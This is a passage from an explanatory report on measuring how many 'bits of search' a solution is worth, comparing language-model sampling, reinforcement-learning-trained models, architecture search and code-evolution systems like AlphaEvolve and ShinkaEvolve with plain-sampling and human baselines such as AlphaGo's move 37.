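Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, measured an average surprisal of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token on 925 Reddit stories, using a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. They assume three or four characters per token, which gives roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character. At that rate, a 200-token passage, the length of the function discussed earlier, would carry about 740 bits, compared with 3,322 under the uniform distribution. Data compression gives similar numbers, because a file compressed with a model's probabilities takes up about as many bits as the text's surprisal. *Know Your Limits* (2025) quotes 0.85 bits per byte for Wikipedia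 text compressed with language-model methods, against 2.58 for the ordinary compression program gzip.

| Baseline | Bits per character | Bits for 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 27 symbols | 4.75 | 4,755 |
| Letter frequencies only (Shannon) | 4.03 | 4,030 |
| gzip, on Wikipedia (*Know Your Limits*) | 2.58 | 2,580 |
| Human guessers with 100 letters of context (Shannon) | 0.6–1.3 | 600–1,300 |
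| Llama-3.3-70B, on Reddit stories (Zhong and colleagues) | about 0.9–1.2 | about 920–1,230 |
| Language-model compression, on Wikipedia (*Know Your Limits*) | 0.85 | 850 |

The texts and alphabets differ from row to row, so the table can't show whether people or models predict better. Scheibner and colleagues, for example, allowed 93 characters, including capitals and punctuation, and a uniform distribution over those characters gives 6.5 bits per character.

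### One solution and all the solutions

These figures all measure surprisal, and the bits of search for a solution can be far fewer. Suppose a model gives a particular 200-token program a surprisal of 300 bits, and one in 1,000 of its samples solves the task. The solution then counts as about 10 bits of search, not 300. If the other working programs are about as improbable as this one, there are around 2²⁹⁰ of them, differing in variable names, comments, the order of steps and sometimes the method. Adding a long comment to the program would raise its surprisal but leave its bits of search unchanged.

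*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives some idea of how many fewer bits ordinary prose takes when its exact wording doesn't matter. It describes a compression method that asks questions and tries to preserve the meaning and usefulness of a model's answer, but not its wording. The method can sometimes encode an answer in fewer than 10 bits, up to about 100 times smaller than earlier methods that use language models to preserve every character. If 10 bits are enough to recover an equally useful answer, then 10 random bits would recover one with probability at least 1/1,024. The answer should therefore be credited with at most 10 bits against a baseline that already includes the receiving model and the questions. Other answers take more bits, and the method can lose something that a particular reader needed.

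The size of the target region depends on what the checker accepts. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A uniform guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so a correct final answer counts for at most 10 bits relative to uniform guessing. If the checker also requires correct reasoning, the target region is smaller and the bit count is higher.

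Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, checked by hand how much lucky guesses matter. They looked at school mathematics questions that a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. The model had answered 25 of these questions correctly at least once, and for 24 of them at least one of its answers came with valid reasoning. Lucky guesses were therefore a small problem there, though they would matter more for a weaker model given thousands of tries.

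### Estimating how often a sample succeeds

When a program can check the answers, sampling from the model gives an estimate of the probability of the target region. If c of n samples pass, the estimated success rate is c/n, and the solution is worth about log₂(n/c) bits. When successes are rare, the standard error is about 1.44/√c bits, so it depends on the number of successes and hardly at all on the number of samples. The error is about 0.14 bits with 100 successes and 0.7 bits with four.

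Researchers usually publish pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples passes. For one problem with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, estimated it for up to 10,000 samples per problem on mathematics, programming and formal proofs. Putting c/n into the formula would give a slightly biased estimate. They used the exact share of all possible sets of k samples, drawn from the n, that contain at least one success:

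pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Converting a success rate averaged over many problems into bits can be very misleading. Gemma-2B, a small language model, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one sample per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. A rate of 0.02% corresponds to 12.3 bits, but if every problem had that rate, the model would have solved about 86% of them with 10,000 samples. All of the successes came from 7.1% of the problems, where the average success rate must have been near 0.3%, or 8.5 bits. The other 92.9% had no successes, so 12.3 bits is not accurate for either group.

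If none of n samples passes, the samples give only a lower limit on the number of bits a solution is worth. A problem with success rate p produces no successes with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. After 10,000 failures, the rate is below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, so a solution is worth at least 11.7 bits. Each doubling of the number of failures adds one bit to this lower limit. There is no upper limit, because the true rate may be one in a million, one in a trillion or zero. Brown and colleagues found that none of the eight Pythia models, which they suspect had seen less code in training, solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 samples.

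Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tried to estimate what lies beyond that limit. For any single problem, the chance of still having no solution shrinks exponentially with the number of samples k. Averaged over a set of problems, it often shrinks much more slowly, as k^(−b). They proved that for large k this happens if the density of success rates p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does. They confirmed the pattern on 128 mathematics problems.

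In bits, Schaeffer and colleagues' result means that the share of problems whose solutions are worth more than B bits falls in proportion to 2^(−bB). If b is 0.5, for example, that share halves with every two extra bits. They take n samples per problem, fit a curve to the measured success rates, and use the number of unsolved problems to estimate how much of the distribution lies below 1/n. On artificial data, this method estimated b with about a tenth of the usual method's error. However, the curve's shape is an assumption, and n samples can't distinguish a problem with a success rate of 1 in 100n from an impossible one.

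### What the prompt contributes

The model prior changes with the prompt, and researchers who detect machine-written text call one version of this difficulty the capybara problem. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a story about a capybara who studies the stars. Given that request, the story's surprisal might be only 100 bits. A detector that sees the story without the request might calculate 300 bits, because a story about a capybara astronomer is much less likely without the prompt. Since machine-written text usually has low surprisal, the detector may classify the story as human-written.

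Both figures are correct, and the 200-bit difference measures the prompt's contribution. Xie and colleagues use a difference of this kind as the numerator of their measure of human contribution. The prompt affects bits of search in the same way. A prompt that names the right algorithm raises the success rate, so the same working program gets fewer bits, and whoever wrote the prompt supplied the rest.

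Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how prompts affect what models write. They converted a model's average entropy per token into a branching factor, the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. A branching factor of 8 corresponds to 3 bits per token. More informative prompts mostly changed the branching factor at the start of an answer and how fast it fell. Later in the answer, different prompts for the same task had about the same branching factor, because the model was by then relying on its own earlier text.

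### Pretrained and tuned versions

Tuning a model to follow instructions changed the branching factor far more. Yang and colleagues found that this tuning cut the branching factor of Llama models by a factor of two to five, or 1 to 2.3 bits per token. The drop was greatest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to less than 0.3.

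Changing the baseline from a pretrained model to its tuned version can lower the surprisal of an answer typical of the tuned model by hundreds of bits, and it raises the surprisal of an answer in a style that tuning discourages.

Changing the prompt can reproduce some of the drop in branching factor caused by tuning. When Yang and colleagues gave a pretrained model a short opening in the style of a tuned one, its branching factor also fell quickly. They suggest that tuning mostly steers a model towards predictable kinds of answer it could already produce. If so, a pretrained model with such an opening may be a similar baseline to the tuned model, while the pretrained model without it is a very different one.

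### Temperature, cut-offs and length limits

Even with the model and prompt fixed, a sampling program has to turn the model's probabilities into text. The program's temperature setting, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged, and lower temperatures shift probability towards likely tokens.

Suppose a solution depends on a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 changes these to 91% and 9%. The choice then adds 3.5 bits instead of 2.3 if the solution requires the less likely token, and 0.14 bits instead of 0.32 if it requires the more likely one.

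Many programs also apply a cut-off called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a given total and discards the rest. With a top-p of 0.9 and T = 0.6, the 91% token reaches the total on its own, so the other token becomes impossible and a solution that needs it would be credited with infinitely many bits. A reported number of bits is therefore incomplete without both the temperature and the top-p. Yue and colleagues sampled at T = 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, while Yang and colleagues used T = 1 and a top-p of 0.9.

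The limit on a response's length also matters, because a model that runs out of room before giving its answer fails. Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, measured how often this happens to a small reasoning model (the base model) and to DeepScaleR, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards a model for answers that a program can check.

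With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the base model reached the limit on 30.6% of its answers and DeepScaleR on 12.2%. With a limit of 32,000, the figures were 5.6% and 0.4%. If the cut-off answers would otherwise have been right as often as the others, the 8,000-token limit would add about 0.53 bits to any solution measured against the base model, but only 0.19 against DeepScaleR.

These differences are big enough to change conclusions. Yang compared the two models' chances of success on the same 1,000 problems with different numbers of samples. DeepScaleR stayed ahead for any number of samples up to 64 under the 8,000-token limit, but the base model overtook it by a statistically significant margin under the 32,000-token limit.

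### Training moves the search into the prior

RLVR samples many answers, checks them, and makes the successful ones more likely next time. This selection would otherwise have to happen each time someone used the model. After training, the model's own distribution includes some of this selection, so search is credited with fewer bits for finding the same solution.

Yang reports that the base model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems in 14 out of 128 attempts. ProRL, which was trained from the same base model with RLVR, performed very differently on the two problems.

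| Problem and model | Successes in 128 attempts | Bits for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, base model | 14 | 3.2 |
| First problem, ProRL | 105 | 0.3 |
| Second problem, base model | 14 | 3.2 |
| Second problem, ProRL | 0 | at least 5.4 (95% confidence) |

In each half of the attempts, ProRL solved the first problem more than 50 times out of 64 and never solved the second, so the difference isn't due to luck.

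If a system built around ProRL solves the first problem every time, 2.9 of its 3.2 bits against the base model come from the training. Tracking a system's bits of search over several years therefore requires keeping one version of the model, with its prompt and settings, as a fixed baseline. Otherwise the count may fall because the model has improved, even if the search hasn't changed.

The number of bits credited also falls when a stronger model replaces a weaker one as the reference. In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested three models on a set of real software bugs, using the same tools. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt, GPT-4o 24.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7%. These averages correspond to 2.7, 2.1 and 1.9 bits. Success rates varied widely between bugs, but a fix of typical difficulty was worth the most bits against the weakest model.

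On average, RLVR has the same effect. In an experiment by Yue and colleagues, it raised the share of training problems that a model solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, a fall from 1.9 bits to 1.2. But it lowered the share solved in at least one of 256 attempts. Training increased both the number of problems that models solved nearly every time and the number they never solved. Raising the temperature until the trained model was as unpredictable as the base model helped only slightly.

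Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models better at reaching answers the base model could already find, without adding new ones. Part of their evidence was that the trained model's answers to two AIME problems had among the lowest perplexities under the base model. Perplexity is a measure of average surprisal per token. A low value is weak evidence that the base model would produce such answers, because small surprisals add up. An answer of 2,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2 has a surprisal of about 526 bits, so nobody would ever sample it word for word. The base model's success rate is a better test, since it counts every solution that reaches the right answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that enough samples of random tokens would solve any problem, so their claim makes sense only for a realistic number of attempts.

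Later work disputes how general the pattern is. Yang re-examined nine publicly available RLVR models under token limits between 3,000 and 16,000. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, with the trained model ahead at few attempts and behind at many, and that result did not survive correction for testing nine models. With a 32,000-token limit and 1,060 problems that DeepScaleR hadn't trained on, two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed crossovers between about 10 and 60 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no supported loss. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) also found that results varied with model size. On AIME problems, a trained 7-billion-parameter model and its base model crossed over, but a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base throughout. On logic puzzles, training helped at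 both sizes. All these models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems.

Yang also found why real crossovers happen. When the base model solved a problem only once in 128 to 256 attempts and the trained model could still solve it, the trained model was usually more likely to succeed, typically by a factor of two to seven. But 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve became practically impossible for the trained model. On those, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake, and more than 99% of its attempts ended normally with an answer. It still failed on most of these problems when Yang started it off with up to 4,096 tokens of the base model's correct reasoning.

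These few problems outweigh the gains elsewhere when the number of attempts is large. If training cuts a problem's success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 2.5%, and a correct answer goes from 6.6 bits to 13.3. RLVR rewards the model's own attempts, and training a model on examples it didn't generate seems to avoid the loss. When Yang trained a model on worked examples, it stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 4,096, while all four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind at around 200. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

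## Experiments that compare search with plain sampling

The success rate of plain samples determines how many bits a solution is credited with, but not how many of those bits come from a particular search system. Measuring the system's share requires running it and the plain sampler on the same problem with the same budget. Researchers who automate the design of neural networks learned this around 2019, after several years of comparing their methods with baselines that were too weak.

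### Random designs in architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program, rather than an engineer, chooses the structure of a neural network. People still design the search space, the set of structures the program can choose from. They usually fix the overall layout and leave some choices open, such as which operation connects two layers. The natural baseline makes each of these choices at random, so it searches blindly within a space that people designed.

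Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, found that published comparisons had tested very few random designs. The paper that introduced ENAS, a leading method, used one. The paper that introduced DARTS, another leading method, used 8 on a language task and 24 on an image task. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. To test more designs in that time, they trained many briefly, kept the best quarter, trained those four times as long, and repeated the process. This let them try more than 300 designs on the language task and more than 700 on the image task.

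Lower scores are better on both tasks. On the language task, perplexity was 59.4 for the small random baseline, 56.4 for the larger one and 55.7 for DARTS. On the image task, the average error rates were 3.29%, 3.03% and 2.76%. DARTS still scored best against the larger baseline, but its lead shrank from 3.7 points to 0.7 on the language task and halved on the image task. Picking the best of 8 designs applies at most 3 bits of selection, and picking the best of 300 applies at most 8.2, so the published language baseline was up to 5 bits too weak.

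Li and Talwalkar suggested reporting a method's "multiple of random search", meaning how many times as much computing random search needs to match it. The base-2 logarithm of that multiple is the method's advantage in bits, so a multiple of eight is an advantage of 3 bits. They also noted that one could in principle convert any result into an equivalent number of random designs, by finding its place in the distribution of true performance over random designs. That number is 1/P(T), and its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits of search.

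The conversion is possible for NASBench-101, a database that records the trained accuracy of all 423,624 designs in one small space. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Yu, Sciuto and colleagues ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO ten times each in this space and reported the best rank each method reached. All three methods save time by weight sharing, which means training one large network that contains every design and evaluating each design with the weights from its part of that network. They also ran ENAS and NAO without weight sharing, using the true accuracies from the database.

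| Method | Best rank in ten runs | Bits | Chance that ten random picks all do worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS, weight sharing | 96,939 | 2.1 | 7% |
| DARTS, weight sharing | 57,079 | 2.9 | 24% |
| Ten random picks (median) | about 28,400 | 3.9 | 50% |
| NAO, weight sharing | 19,552 | 4.4 | 62% |
| ENAS, true accuracies | 4,610 | 6.5 | 90% |
| NAO, true accuracies | 3,543 | 6.9 | 92% |

The bits are log₂(423,624 / rank), and the percentages for the search methods match the formula (1 − rank/423,624)¹⁰. With weight sharing, ENAS and DARTS did worse than ten random picks typically do. NAO did slightly better, but its final design always came from its randomly drawn starting pool. Yu and colleagues blame weight sharing, because the correlation between designs' rankings with shared weights and after full training was only 0.195, where 1 means perfect agreement.

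The last two rows overstate the search methods' advantage because ENAS and NAO learned from the accuracies of designs they looked up during the search, while the baseline picks ten designs blindly. The best of 83 random designs from the database would at least match NAO's rank of 3,543 half the time. NAO's 6.9 bits therefore show an advantage over random search only if its ten runs together looked up fewer than about 83 designs.

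### Who supplied the bits

When a random design does nearly as well as a searched one, the search may be poor, or the space may contain few bad designs. *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) found hardly any bad designs in the popular DARTS space. All 214 random designs that they fully trained from it classified between 96.18% and 97.56% of test images correctly. Choosing the best of the 214 took up to 7.7 bits of selection and gained about half a point over the average. Part of that gain was luck, since retraining the same design from a different random start changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average.

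Changes to the training recipe, such as training for longer or distorting the training images, shifted accuracy by more than 3 points. The same team compared eight search methods with random designs from each method's search space on five sets of images. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the searched designs did worse on average than the random ones.

Most of the bits in these results therefore came from the people who built the space and the recipe. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) similarly notes that random search does well in spaces already known to produce good designs. Against a wider baseline, such as every network an engineer could write down, a random design from the DARTS space might score many bits, but the space's designers would deserve the credit.

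Search contributes more when people build less knowledge into the search space. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested their method, TuNAS, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in three search spaces of increasing size. For comparison, they kept only random designs that ran about as fast as the ones TuNAS found.

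| Search space | Designs | One random design | Best of 20 | Best of 250 | TuNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | about 10²¹ | 74.1% | 75.4% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Enlarged ProxylessNAS | about 10²⁸ | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.8% | 76.4% |
| Based on MobileNetV3 | about 10⁴³ | 71.7% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 76.6% |

In the smallest space, people had already tuned the output size of each layer. The enlarged space leaves those sizes to the program. As a result, the average random design lost 2 points while TuNAS lost none, so the search was supplying bits that the designers had supplied before.

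Since none of the 250 random designs matched TuNAS, its result is worth at least 6.4 bits with 95% confidence. In the smallest space, the number of possible designs limits the result to about 70 bits. One TuNAS run uses as much compute as training 15 to 30 random designs, which would give random search up to 4.9 bits. TuNAS was therefore ahead by at least 1.5 bits at equal compute. Narrowing the range further would require training many more random designs.

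### Language models that write the candidates

Since 2023, researchers have applied the same idea to computer programs, with a language model proposing the candidates. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model with an automatic evaluator and beat the best known results on some mathematical problems. Google DeepMind built FunSearch and later AlphaEvolve, which keeps a population of programs (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). In each round, language models rewrite some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the results.

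Both systems evaluate many programs. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that earlier systems evaluate thousands of programs per problem. Their own system, from Sakana AI, is designed to waste fewer. It discards programs that are too similar to earlier ones, favours whichever language model has recently produced the biggest improvements, and periodically adds a summary of what has worked to the next prompts.

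The main example is packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1. The circles may differ in size but must not overlap, and the goal is to maximize the sum of their radii. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 2.634 to 2.63586, and ShinkaEvolve then reached 2.63598 with 150 programs.

According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes a similar system, ShinkaEvolve's checker allows overlaps of up to 10⁻⁷, while AlphaEvolve's allows none. The looser check does not explain the gap of 0.00012 between the two results, because shrinking every radius by 10⁻⁷ removes any such overlap and lowers the sum of the radii by only 0.0000026.

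### Running the plain sampler

The obvious baseline for these systems is the model prior for the same prompt. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this baseline on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Its plain sampler draws up to 2,000 independent programs from the model and keeps the best.

They also tested sequential conditioned sampling, which uses a little feedback. It first samples a batch of 20 programs from the model. For each new program after that, it shows the model three random programs from that batch that ran successfully, along with their scores. It chooses the three regardless of score, so it never selects for quality. After ten batches it starts again from scratch, and six such trials produce 1,200 programs.

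Both methods were compared with ShinkaEvolve because AlphaEvolve isn't publicly available. Each method used models from the Gemini 2.5 family, with a budget of $20 per problem and a prompt that gave few hints. ShinkaEvolve wrote 500 to 800 programs within that budget.

| Circle-packing search | Programs | Best sum of radii | log₂ of programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, as first published | 150 | 2.63598 | 7.2 |
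| ShinkaEvolve, few hints, $20 | 500–800 | 2.63598 | 9.0–9.6 |
| Sequential sampling, few hints | 1,200 | 2.63598 | 10.2 |
| Plain sampling, few hints | 2,000 | 2.632 | 11.0 |
| Plain sampling, improved prompt | 1,000 | 2.63598 | 10.0 |
| AlphaEvolve | unknown | 2.63586 | unknown |

The sequential sampler had reached 2.63590 after spending $20, and it needed the rest of its 1,200 programs to match ShinkaEvolve. The improved prompt in the fifth row included a function that calculates the largest possible radii for the centres a program has chosen.

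The last column gives bits of search only if the tries are independent, they share the same model, prompt and checker, and the success rate is about one over the number of tries. Plain sampling makes independent tries, but each ShinkaEvolve program builds on earlier ones, so its 7.2 is only the logarithm of the number of programs it tried.

One can estimate what the evolutionary method adds by comparing its success rate with that of the same number of plain samples. If exactly one of the 1,000 samples with the improved prompt reached the record, the estimated rate is 1 in 1,000, and at least one of 150 plain samples would reach the record 14% of the time. A system that always succeeds with 150 programs would then have an advantage of 2.8 bits. But a single success is weak evidence about a rate, and the 95% range for the advantage is about 0.8 to 8 bits. The prompts also differed, which biases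 the comparison in an unknown direction.

When both methods got the same few hints, ShinkaEvolve reached the record in one run out of three, and 2,000 plain samples never did. With 95% confidence, the success rate of plain sampling is therefore at most 0.15% per sample, so the record is worth at least 9.4 bits relative to plain sampling. But at a rate of 0.15%, 800 plain samples would reach the record 70% of the time, so the experiment doesn't show that ShinkaEvolve succeeds more often than plain sampling with the same number of programs.

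Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The average ranks were 1.8 for sequential sampling, 1.9 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.3 for plain sampling. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so these gaps may be partly due to chance.

These results are stronger evidence against complicated pipelines than against feedback. Sequential sampling is a search, since the model sees earlier programs and their scores. It has three settings, whereas a system like ShinkaEvolve has tens, and the results didn't clearly justify the extra complexity. Plain sampling, which is the true model prior, came last on average.

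On one problem, AlphaEvolve far outperformed every method that cost $20. The kissing-number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, in this case in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve raised the best known figure from 592 to 593, while ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both samplers reached 438. Gideoni and colleagues observe that language models tend to build an answer to this problem from scratch instead of extending known ones. AlphaEvolve's success may come from a better search, a larger budget or a better starting point, and nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which.

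### Hints, formulations and models

The prompt supplied some of ShinkaEvolve's bits. Its default prompt for circle packing includes the best known result, along with hints to put larger circles in the centre and to use particular optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve found the record in three runs out of three with that prompt, and in one run out of three with a prompt that gave few hints. This tripling of the success rate corresponds to 1.6 bits, but if the prompt made no difference, both failures would still fall in the few-hints group one time in five by chance.

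When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve's prompt, with its hints, to the two samplers, the samplers' best packings got worse, at 2.626 for plain sampling and 2.621 for sequential sampling. They suspect that the prompt's writers tuned it to correct the kinds of mistake that ShinkaEvolve makes. If so, part of the search happened before the run began, and the count of 150 programs does not include it.

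How people state a problem can matter more than which search method they use. One of the nine problems asks for the smallest upper bound in an inequality about a function and its Fourier transform. Earlier mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by adjusting a few coefficients in a formula, and every system, including AlphaEvolve, improved this to 0.3521 with the same formula. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the formula to allow more coefficients and avoid rounding errors. Plain sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

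All the methods stopped at 0.3521 under the old formula, so 0.3482 was probably impossible there. If so, any baseline confined to that formula would credit the result with infinitely many bits. Plain sampling finds it easily under the new formula, so the difference in bits comes from the person who rewrote the formula. A person's choices can also limit the results. When the researchers capped the radius of each circle at 0.1, all three methods got stuck at 2.514.

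*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that guided it to valid solutions. A count of the programs AlphaEvolve tried does not include this work.

Some of the bits also come from the language model. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), ShinkaEvolve with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, reached 2.23 to 2.26 on the 26 circles. Plain sampling from Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 2.632. The budgets may have differed, but this gap is about a hundred times the gap between plain sampling and ShinkaEvolve when both use Gemini models.

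### When the judge is noisy

A search can also be credited with too many bits. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design "scaffolds", which are sequences of calls to a small language model that together answer competition mathematics questions. Following earlier work, they scored each scaffold on 30 questions, three times each, and kept each method's highest scorer. For every method, including plain sampling, the chosen scaffold's accuracy was more than 10 points lower on new questions. A simple scaffold that runs the model several times on the same question and takes the most common answer lost about 5 points and did better than all of them.

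A rough calculation explains the size of the drop. If each of the 90 answers were an independent coin flip, the score would have a standard error of about 5 points, and the luckiest of 50 equally good scaffolds would score about 12 points too high. Much of the apparent 5.6 bits of selection from choosing one scaffold out of 50 was therefore selection for luck.

When Gideoni and colleagues scored the scaffolds ten times instead of three, the probability that a scaffold from ShinkaEvolve would beat one from plain sampling was 0.49. Rescoring the most promising scaffolds on more questions let plain sampling find one about as good as the majority vote.

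Their results in two further fields were mixed. On ten programming contests where the answer can always be improved, each method wrote 50 programs, and both samplers beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten data-science competitions with a 24-hour limit, plain sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on only two, while sequential sampling did so on six. Programs for these competitions almost never run on the first attempt, so both samplers needed a step that fixes errors until the program works. Feedback from error messages evidently matters in these competitions, even if selecting between programs doesn't.

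### How developers have responded

Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, was involved in the test. Risi works there, Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern, and Robert Lange, the first author of the ShinkaEvolve paper, helped with the runs. The team adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because it was not competitive with the samplers at its defaults, so poor handling is unlikely to explain the result.

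Gideoni and colleagues also cite a 2026 study led by George Tsoukalas, whose authors include three of AlphaEvolve's developers. In that study, a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, on budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment. This partly addresses the concern that simple methods keep up only on small budgets.

Other developers have begun to include the simple method in their tests. *ExpEvolve* (2026), a paper on a newer pipeline, runs sequential sampling alongside ShinkaEvolve. It also tests a version that adds only ShinkaEvolve's running summary of what has worked, which isolates that component's contribution. *CodeEvolve* (2025), written before the simple baselines came out, reports beating ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets. Beating another pipeline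 is weak evidence that a system earns many bits against the model prior, because the other pipeline may earn few.

### Reinforcement learning against its base model

Reinforcement learning raises the same question about a model instead of a pipeline: whether the trained model finds solutions that its base model lacks or only finds the same solutions more often. As the previous section described, Yue and colleagues compared the trained and base models over many attempts and concluded that training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. They also compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, which performed about equally well and all fell far short of using everything the base model could already do.

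Their design counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, which gives the base model the benefit of a perfect checker. With 256 attempts, the checker supplies up to 8 bits. The design can show that the base model is able to produce correct answers, but someone without a checker couldn't tell which ones are correct. It can't show that the model is unable to produce an answer, because 256 failures only bound the success rate below about 1.2% at 95% confidence, which corresponds to at least 6.4 bits.

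*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses no checker. It samples from the base model's power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete text to some power above 1 and rescales the results to add up to 1. This resembles lowering the temperature, but temperature changes the probabilities one token at a time, so sampling can miss a good text that starts with an unlikely word.

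Suppose an answer can start with word A, at 60%, or word B, at 40%. After A, the model gives each of ten continuations 10%. After B, it gives one continuation 100%. The text starting with B therefore has a probability of 40%, and each text starting with A has 6%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives B a share of 0.16 / (0.16 + 10 × 0.0036), or 82%. Squaring the probabilities of single words, which is what a temperature of 0.5 does, gives B only 31%.

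Nobody can calculate the power distribution directly for long texts, because rescaling requires adding up the probabilities of every possible text, each raised to a power. Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to a text and accepts or rejects it based on the probability the model assigns to the result. With one answer per question and no additional training or outside signal, the method did about as well as a leading reinforcement-learning algorithm, and sometimes better.

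The result shows that sharpening the base model's distribution is enough to match the average accuracy of such training. Training may still do more, because two methods with the same average may solve different problems, as the base model and ProRL did on the two AIME problems in the last section. Power sampling also favours texts to which the base model already assigns high probability, so it can't help with a solution that the base model makes very unlikely.

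These comparisons depend on how well the evaluator tests the base model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that the quality and length of the worked examples in the prompt could substantially change base models' mathematics scores. On hard problems, its developers dropped the examples because they can limit how long a model reasons, and drew many samples because base models often make formatting errors. If a base model fails only because it puts its answer in the wrong format, the training appears to have supplied more bits than it did.

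Even follow-up work on power sampling doesn't always control for prompts and settings. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) compares its method with seven others, including three later versions of power sampling and a best-of-32 baseline, which can apply up to 5 bits of selection. It takes all seven sets of scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods, so some of the differences in scores may come from how each paper ran its experiments.

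*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that training can add abilities. Good evidence would be a problem that the trained model solves often and the base model almost never solves. If the trained model succeeds half the time and the base model fails all 10,000 attempts, training has supplied at least 10.7 bits on that problem, at 95% confidence.

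The choice of problems can make a trained model appear to have gained abilities when it hasn't. Suppose the base and trained models both have a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems on any attempt. In 128 attempts per problem, the base model will fail completely on about 276 of them. If researchers then give the trained model 128 attempts at each of those 276, it will solve about 200, and they may conclude that training added new abilities. The base model would also solve about 200 of them if given 128 new attempts at each, so researchers need to use one set of base-model samples to choose the problems and a separate set for the comparison.

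## Human play and human work as the baseline

Researchers can run a plain sampler on the same problem thousands of times, but they can't have a person approach it afresh each time. A human baseline therefore has to come from records of what many people did, or from a model trained on them. Board games offer some of the best records because online servers store every move and the rules determine which moves were possible.

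### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game looked so odd that a commentator checked his screen for a mistake. Google later said that, according to its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing that move. Under this human baseline, the move has a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

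A uniform baseline gives move 37 fewer bits than the human baseline does. A Go board has 361 points, and 36 stones were played before move 37, which left about 325 points empty. Choosing any given one of them at random has a surprisal of 8.3 bits. People were about 31 times less likely to play the move than a random chooser, so the human baseline raises the figure by 5 bits.

Human baselines usually lower the count, as they did for the 200-token function, because people do better than random guessing. But Go players had learned to avoid this move. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, told Google Arts & Culture that it went against all conventional teaching. Training makes players favour moves that usually work, so they can be less likely than a random player to choose a good move that the teaching rules out.

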